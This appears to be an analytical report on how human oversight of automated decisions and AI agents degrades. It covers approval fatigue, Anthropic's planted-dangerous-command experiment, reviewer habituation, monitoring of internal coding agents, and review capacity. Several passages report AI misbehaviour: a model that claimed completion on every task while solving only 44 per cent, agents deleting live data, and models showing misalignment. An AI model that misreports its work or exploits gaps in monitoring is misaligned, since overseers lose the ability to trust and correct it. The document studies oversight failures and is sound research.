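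Australia rehired later and on a larger scale. After the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the government announced 3,000 new employees for Services Australia, the department's successor, costing A$228 million that financial year. The minister, Bill Shorten, said the previous government had cut 3,800 frontline staff, according to the Department of Social Services' *3,000 Staffing Boost for Services Australia*. He presented the hiring as a return of human oversight, but most of the benefits he listed were shorter phone waits and faster payments. Robodebt had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone almost four years earlier, so the number of its notices can't explain the hiring. A scandal and a change of government explain it better, which favours the view that staffing follows outside pressure.

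The Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted all the numbered recommendations, at least in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney considers the reforms better at protecting individual rights than at removing the structural causes of such schemes. Australia's anti-corruption commission investigated only whether particular people had acted corruptly, so it did not assess how well the new arrangements work (NACC, 2026).

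Australia's automated "targeted compliance framework" penalises people on benefits who miss obligations such as appointments. The government suspended some of its most severe penalties because of software errors and failures to apply the law properly. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that in October 2026, after more than two years, the government confirmed that these penalties would resume within a week. The employment department promised changes to the software and better guidance and training for staff. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

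## Do the people who remain still review?

Michigan's investigators approved thousands of fraud findings that the state later withdrew, so restoring human review of each decision does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. Experiments with AI agents provide more direct evidence, because the researchers know which of the agent's actions are wrong. In the largest experiment, people approved a clearly dangerous command 86 per cent of the time.

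### Why attention fails

The problem is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers had taken over routine control. The operators' two remaining jobs were to watch the computer and to take over when it failed.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

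Taking over from automation requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and operators get both from running it. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

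Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, and their attention also declines over a session as they handle repeated requests for approval, an effect called approval fatigue. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, can affect even the first case of the day, because reviewers see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. A break may reduce fatigue, but it won't correct this bias.

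Better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. As a simplified example, suppose checking a file properly costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. The bonus needed to cover that effort is $20 if one file in 20 is wrong, but $1,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong.

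A backlog adds to the problem. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks only drafts whose risk of error exceeds a threshold. When risky drafts become more common, the reviewer's time becomes scarcer and the threshold rises, so some drafts that the reviewer would have checked on a quiet day go through unread.

### The Claude Code experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic compared people with the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, where the agent asked for permission before running commands. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ran. The classifier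 judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but requires someone to answer every prompt.

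Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 per cent of commands overall, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people too. At their overall rate, testers would have caught about 16, which would have raised the combined rate only to 90.5 per cent. A second reviewer can be useful, but only if they are attentive. One who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the combined rate to about 94.5 per cent.

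Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this fall, but part of it may occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later group. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, since testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on.

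People may be more careful at work than the experiment suggests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Each saw only one planted error, of an obvious kind, which is little evidence of how people handle subtler mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. However, people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and these testers still missed most of the commands.

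### What users approve in practice

In Anthropic's data from real use, users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic post gave 93 per cent. These data are harder to interpret because, as with VioGén's recommendations, users may have approved so often because most of the commands were safe.

When the agent presented a plan for approval, however, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A plan describes what the agent will do, so users can compare it with what they wanted without understanding each command. They may pay more attention to questions they can answer. But many rejections were probably requests for a different approach rather than responses to danger, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

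Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

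These are shares of flagged sessions, which may differ from the shares of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 sessions with the classifier. Manual approval would then have about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 and the classifier about seven, so the classifier would look slightly worse. People who approve commands by hand may also do riskier work.

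Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It acknowledged in its earlier post that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. The experiment measured typical testers, and a specialist overseeing a system they know well may do far better.

People also did better in an experiment with more errors to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language,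 and over a third of the actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command. But people may welcome some unrequested actions, as 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

Many real prompts are much less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

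### Reviewing the same agents for months

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful as they got used to agents. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and when in a hurry they sometimes did not review the action at all. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in records of 11,429 reviews. Each of the 400 reviewers had repeatedly judged changes that AI agents proposed to open-source software during seven months of 2025.

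The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later part, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. The code changes under review had not become noticeably smaller. Response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that may have been time in a queue.

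Approval may have risen because the agents improved. Their developers updated them during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also reduced their comments most. This is weak evidence, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, whereas improved agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

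Inattentive approval could also affect later agents. Mitchell and colleagues say that companies use approval rates to evaluate agents and may train on them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries over ones that reveal problems. They raise this as a risk but did not measure it.

### Whether a better display helps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

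In the first study, participants worked with the normal display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The agent and its user got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Six times the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. Participants found the display long and repetitive. Several had doubts about the agent's work but decided not to check.

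The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps, and 65 per cent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Some of the gap may be because the tasks differed between displays.

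For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new display and tested it against the old one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display, down from 271 with the old one, but their accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

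Participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared beside any requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the new display look like a clear success.

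With only 12 participants, all from one technology company, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

In programming too, reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which describes a similar experiment, defines a silent defect as one that breaks a less obvious requirement or fails in an unusual case but still passes the visible checks. A blatant defect makes those checks fail, which leaves much less for the reviewer to do.

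### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The loss of junior posts may prevent people from learning the work, but experts may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence of this decline among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6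 to 10.5).

The patients in the two periods differed, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

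According to The Hospitalist, the researchers thought the change was real because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But Zhou notes that the study had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 30.0 per cent after it was removed. Six of them did worse afterwards and five did better. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error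 still includes a fall of about five percentage points.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of a reviewer who normally relies on AI and must sometimes manage without it. Such a reviewer may still do better overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it.

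### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They propose six kinds of remedy:

- Friction: reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question about what their approval assumes.
- Fewer, better-chosen decisions: the agent works within set limits and presents a finished piece of work as one batch, while software checks whatever needs no judgement.
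- Monitoring of reviewers: the organisation plants errors and tracks whether people spend less time, disagree less or stop asking for evidence.
- Practice: reviewers regularly do the work without AI and learn which errors to expect.
- Rest and rotation: reviewers take compulsory breaks, work in shifts and move between tasks.
- Job design: reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets that discourage careful work.

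Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures but acknowledge drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder, and an employer could use the monitoring data to rate staff.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it runs. They agree that better tools are necessary but warn that clearer explanations may not solve the problem, since explanations can increase misplaced trust, as happened with the new Magentic-UI display. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour.

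There is little evidence that the remedies work when people review AI agents. Yu and colleagues recommended rotating reviewers but did not test it. Anthropic planted errors to measure testers' performance, but did not examine whether doing so regularly would make testers more alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers immediately after each test that the error was planted might avoid this. But if real errors occur once in 10,000 cases and planted ones once in 100, the test measures how well reviewers find errors that are much more common than real ones, and reviewers may do worse if the planting stops.

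Yan comes closest to testing what happens when people have fewer decisions to make. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or was forbidden to act. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter.

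Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved 67 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's experiment can't establish that. In a third group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People in this group approved 46 per cent of the overreach, so asking them about fewer harmless actions did not make them noticeably stricter. But 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to matter, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately after the initial random assignment.

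Reviewing whole plans may work better than setting rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approve-or-reject prompts, and the 39 per cent rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people read plans. A good test would be to plant the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group caught it. With plan review, someone would still have to check that the agent kept to the plan.

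Most of the remedies also take up reviewers' time. If a team of ten spent a tenth of its hours on unaided practice, a tenth on planted cases and a tenth on extra breaks, it would have seven people's time left for real cases. To keep the same coverage and time per case, the organisation would need more than 14 reviewers, even if the volume of decisions did not grow.

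## Oversight of AI agents at scale

Most people who oversee AI agents are the agents' users, who check the work between other tasks, rather than members of a review team whose shifts and training an employer could rearrange. At Anthropic, whose staff use its agents heavily, the agents that employees ran themselves worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August 2026 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026).

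### How agents differ from earlier systems

A fraud model only scores a payment, whereas an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as planning how to make progress, acting with the tools available, observing the result and starting again. To fix one fault in a program, an agent might open 20 files, edit three of them and run the tests five times.

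A low error rate per step can produce a high error rate per task. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). An auditor who sampled single steps would report an error rate of 1 per cent while about 40 per cent of tasks were failing. Real agents often do better because they can notice a failed step and try again, but the auditor would still have to check whole tasks to find out how often tasks fail.

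An agent's tasks also vary much more than those of a credit model, which a bank can test on past loans because it does one job. In Lijo's example, 352 audits that find no errors support an error rate below 0.85 per cent, but only if they all cover the same kind of case. An agent that does 200 kinds of work would need 70,400 such audits for the same assurance about each kind, and a new version of the underlying model could make many of the results out of date.

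There is also no list of agents to work from. A bank's validators start from an inventory of models, but SR 26-2 leaves agents out of its guidance, and even the companies that supply the models can't count the agents built on them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed each tool call from customers' software separately, because the researchers had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work. They could follow agents from start to finish only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

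Finally, the person who sets an agent's task usually also approves its steps and judges the result. An Australian compliance officer had training and legal powers and worked almost solely on compliance. An agent's user may have no training in oversight, but does at least know what the agent was supposed to do. No employer counts the minutes users spend checking, so data on oversight labour over time, which are hard to find for platforms and insurers, hardly exist for agents.

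### What the earlier record predicts

If agents follow the pattern of content moderation, trading, bank models and benefits, companies that use more of them should see four developments:

- The number of people per action falls, as at TikTok, where each moderator came to cover twice as many users.
- People stop approving each step and deal with exceptions, as trading firms do.
- Companies add overseers mainly after a failure or a new rule, as Facebook did in 2017 and the Australian government in 2023.
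- Experienced checkers run short before staff in general do, as banks complain about validators.

Nearly all the data for testing these predictions come from software development. Kostov reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* that it accounted for close to half of agent activity on Anthropic's public interface. Reid and colleagues consider software something of an exception, since a programmer can run the code and errors tend to show quickly. Much of the data also come from companies that sell agents.

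### How much code each engineer now answers for

Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, a figure also reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026).

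If an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024, a colleague reading 200 lines an hour could review them in half an hour. At 45 times the output, the colleague would need 22.5 hours to read 4,500 lines, or nearly three working days for every day of production. Reviewing for four hours a day at the same pace, they would get through 18 per cent of the code.

Hiring cannot have made up the difference. The whole company tripled in size over the past year. If the number of engineers also tripled between 2024 and late 2026, total code rose 135-fold. The elasticity of engineers with respect to code was then 200% ÷ 13,400%, or about 0.015. Calculated with logarithms, it was 0.22. The number of engineers is only a stand-in for oversight labour, because engineers could now be spending a much larger part of their day on review.

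Lines of code also exaggerate the growth in decisions, because a model can produce long tests and routine edits that need little thought from a reviewer. Commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report by Wilmers and colleagues. That is a smaller multiple over a shorter period, but an engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' commits in December would still need more than 25 hours to give the new volume the same care.

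Google DeepMind's figures look more reassuring. The company reported in October that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic counted who wrote the code, whereas Google DeepMind counted whether a person took part in the change, so both figures could be true of the same company. If an engineer describes a change in two sentences and Claude writes all the code, the change counts as Claude's work by Anthropic's measure and as one that needed a person by Google DeepMind's.

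Taking part is also different from reviewing. A person may steer an agent at the start without ever reading the result, or carefully review a change that nobody steered. The 88 per cent therefore does not measure the share of changes that people review, but it suggests that labour still depends on volume. If Google DeepMind made ten times as many changes and the share stayed the same, people would have to take part in ten times as many, which they could do only by doing less for each.

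Data from other companies are more limited but consistent with this. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Sarkar, in which organisations that used Cursor's coding agent merged 26 per cent more software changes than organisations that did not. If review hours stayed the same, the review time per merged change would fall by about a fifth. The open-source reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues also commented less over time. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large organisations was already scarce before agents began to propose changes.

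### How much of an agent's work a person could read

At the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to staff hours, an employee who did nothing but watch agents could give each agent hour at most ten minutes. In Anthropic's research teams, where the ratio was 19 to one, the limit was about three minutes. Both figures overstate the time available, because Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that an employee had started and left out agents that run by themselves. Agent hours of both kinds combined passed staff hours in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report.

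Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee, at 250 words a minute, would take to read everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output | Share readable in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% |
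| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

The 424 hours the engineers would need for a week's reading correspond to more than six million words. As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours, so even an engineer who read around the clock would fall behind. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would see about 2 per cent of the text.

Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output. Much of it is running commentary, and a manager does not normally read every note an employee makes. The estimate also assumes that people read code as fast as prose, though most people read it more slowly. It is best used to show how far engineering has diverged from the other departments, where reading everything is still possible or nearly possible.

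Code quality does not seem to have suffered, at least by the available measures. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it, which counts against the idea that agents fill a codebase with work that people soon have to throw away.

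Even at an equal error rate, more code means more errors. Deletions and reversals also depend on somebody noticing a fault, just as successful appeals depend on somebody appealing. If engineers read less of all code, faults could last longer in both kinds without creating a measurable difference between the two.

### From approving steps to handling exceptions

Claude Code asks for permission by default, but users can tell it to approve everything. New users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do it in more than 40 per cent, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

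In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. Anthropic sees their higher rate of interruptions as a sign that they are still paying attention, and they may be. But the rate is per turn, and the number of actions in a turn can grow. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 20, the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per action. Nine interruptions in 100 turns would be 4.5 per 1,000 actions, compared with 5 per 1,000 for a new user who interrupts five times in 100 turns.

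At Anthropic, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August 2025, while the number of human messages per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of an earlier internal study. Tasks became somewhat harder over the same period, so easier work does not explain the change. Among all Claude Code users, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to Kostov.

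Part of the change may be due to settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that manual approval is the default, so some people may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and only later learned how. People who dislike the product also stop using it, so they never become experienced users. Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate, however, and a user who expects half the results to be wrong has good reason to check them all.

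Agents can also raise exceptions themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Escalating this way requires no separate reviewer and takes little of the user's time, but its value depends on whether the agent stops at the right moments. Jarmak describes a test of 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks in which one model handed in work every time, although an independent check found that it had solved only 44 per cent. A user who relied on that model to report difficulties would have missed all its failures.

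Other products place an automated reviewer between the agent and the user. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a classifier that examines only actions not covered by the company's existing rules. It blocks about 4 per cent of those actions and, as in Claude Code, the agent usually tries another approach before asking the user. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of conversations. In the rest, a person may read the result but does not decide on any individual step.

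### What people see at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is the most developed example of having people review only exceptions. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee who worked on the system, reports that the monitoring covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic in March 2026. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done. It sent the more serious cases to people, who reviewed them within 30 minutes.

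By then the monitor had covered almost all sessions, tens of millions in total, and escalated about 1,000 to human reviewers. If it had covered 20 million, people saw one session in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent. If it had covered 50 million, they saw one in 50,000.

Spending half an hour on each escalated session would take 500 hours, about four months' work for one reviewer. Spending 30 seconds on each of 20 million sessions would take nearly 167,000 hours, or a month's work for 1,400 reviewers. No company would hire 1,400 people to review sessions so briefly, and the Cigna case makes it hard to argue that one should.

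The small remainder outside the system matters because one-thousandth of 20 million sessions is still 20,000, up to 20 times as many as people reviewed. OpenAI attributed the remainder mostly to unusual or local set-ups and said it was working to close the gap. The escalated cases also don't show how many serious ones the monitor missed. If reviewers read 3,000 of the other sessions at random and found nothing wrong, up to 20,000 problem sessions could still remain among the 20 million.

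An exception system also needs a way to enforce reviewers' decisions. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that can stop an action from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software proceeds, and recommends testing the gate by rejecting an action and checking whether it stops. When the monitor reads sessions that have already happened, even a reviewer who responds within half an hour may be too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database.

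### Whether checking grew before anything went wrong

The prediction about failures and rules is less well supported. Wilmers and colleagues report that "meta-work", the work of managing agents, rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' agent sessions at Anthropic, and reached 29 per cent in the infrastructure teams. This increase was not required by law and did not follow a scandal. Employees seem to have done more meta-work because they could no longer keep track of their agents any other way.

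Dividing the growth in meta-work per employee (120 per cent) by the growth in commits per engineer (410 per cent) gives a rough elasticity of about 0.3, assuming that both figures cover about the same period and that sessions take about equal time. Labour therefore rose with volume but did not keep pace, whereas at TikTok labour and volume moved in opposite directions.

An automatic classifier read one-line summaries of 2,000 conversations and picked out those about writing instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards, monitoring, and documenting how to work. Only some of this work counts as oversight labour. Watching a dashboard does, but writing an instruction file so that an agent can run for longer may reduce the need for oversight or just increase the volume of automated decisions. Hochstein mentions employees who had one agent sort the requests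 of others, or review another agent's output in a loop. Once such a system is running, its checks require no additional human time.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it is growing fast and studying itself, and it has published no raw data that would let outsiders repeat the analysis. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers other companies, using interviews with people at 58 of its business customers. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. If companies hire fewer people while their agents do more, the number of people per action falls even without layoffs. Finding out whether the reorganised jobs include more checking would require better staffing data.

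OpenAI's response to problems with its models in 2026 only partly fits the prediction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour their developers didn't intend. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it put safeguards in place, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Oversight increased after a failure, as it did at Facebook in 2017, but Facebook announced 3,000 reviewers, while Altman said OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

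That may become the usual pattern. When a platform needed more checking in 2017, only people could do most of it. A company with a capable model can now buy machine review within days and count the spending as a response. Headcount would then stay flat after a scandal even if the company took it seriously, so anyone testing the third view on agents would have to look at monitoring budgets as well as staff. Rules have had little chance to affect hiring so far, because Europe's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

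### Attention ran short before expertise

Anthropic's hiring has shifted away from junior staff, the kind of change Catalini and colleagues feared. The junior share of new hires in technical departments fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and the junior share of the technical workforce fell from 21 to 14 per cent. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

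These are shares of a workforce that was growing quickly. If technical staff tripled, as the whole company did, then every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, would have become 300 by the end, 42 of them junior. Anthropic would be training twice as many beginners, but far fewer for each senior engineer and fewer still for each line of code. Hochstein worries about what happens if the whole industry does the same.

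What managers looked for also changed. In their notes, interviewers put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on technical knowledge of a particular field. This fits poorly with the prediction, which assumed that such knowledge would be scarce. The agents may supply enough of it for a good generalist to check their work, or managers may underrate what they already have plenty of. In the earlier internal study, Anthropic's engineers worried about losing the technical skill that supervising Claude requires, because it is hard to take time to learn when output comes so easily.

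For now, people's time limits oversight more than their skill does. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in employees' sessions, or about 48 minutes of every hour, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80 per cent of delays. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which left less time for answering agents.

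An idle agent is not necessarily a problem. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A person who lets an agent wait while thinking about its question may be doing what an overseer should. The danger is that a manager who sees 48 idle minutes will want to cut the time spent thinking.

### How developers decide what to check

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the 17 developers they interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Many struggled to review agent-written code, and some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. Romanchuk and Bondar had predicted this habit from theory alone.

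Relying on tests is sensible when someone independent has written good ones. A test takes seconds and gives the same result however often it is run. But the research that Dhanorkar and colleagues review includes patches that pass the tests and still don't work. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. The developer then has two pieces of evidence that only appear independent, as with the insurer whose two systems shared half their errors.

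Developers set rules and plan before an agent starts, and the amount of this work depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of steps. Ten minutes of planning covers a task whether it takes 20 steps or 200. Counting only the time people spend reading finished code would leave out this work and understate oversight of agents, perhaps by a lot.

The people interviewed were unusually well placed to oversee agents. Thirteen of the 17 had at least seven years' programming experience, nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked for one large technology company, which also employed the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find the same problems harder. The interviews show what capable people do when they can't check everything, but 17 interviews can't establish how common each habit is or how many mistakes it lets through.

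### When agents start other agents

A user with one agent can follow what it is doing. Many systems now let an agent divide a task among other agents, which may divide their parts again. If each new agent starts three more, for three rounds, one request sets 40 agents to work (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems. A simple queue shows how abruptly this can happen. A person who can answer 60 questions an hour keeps up with agents that ask 50. At 70 questions an hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour, so after an eight-hour day 80 questions are left, and the newest will wait 80 minutes for an answer. At 140 an hour, the backlog reaches 80 within the first hour.

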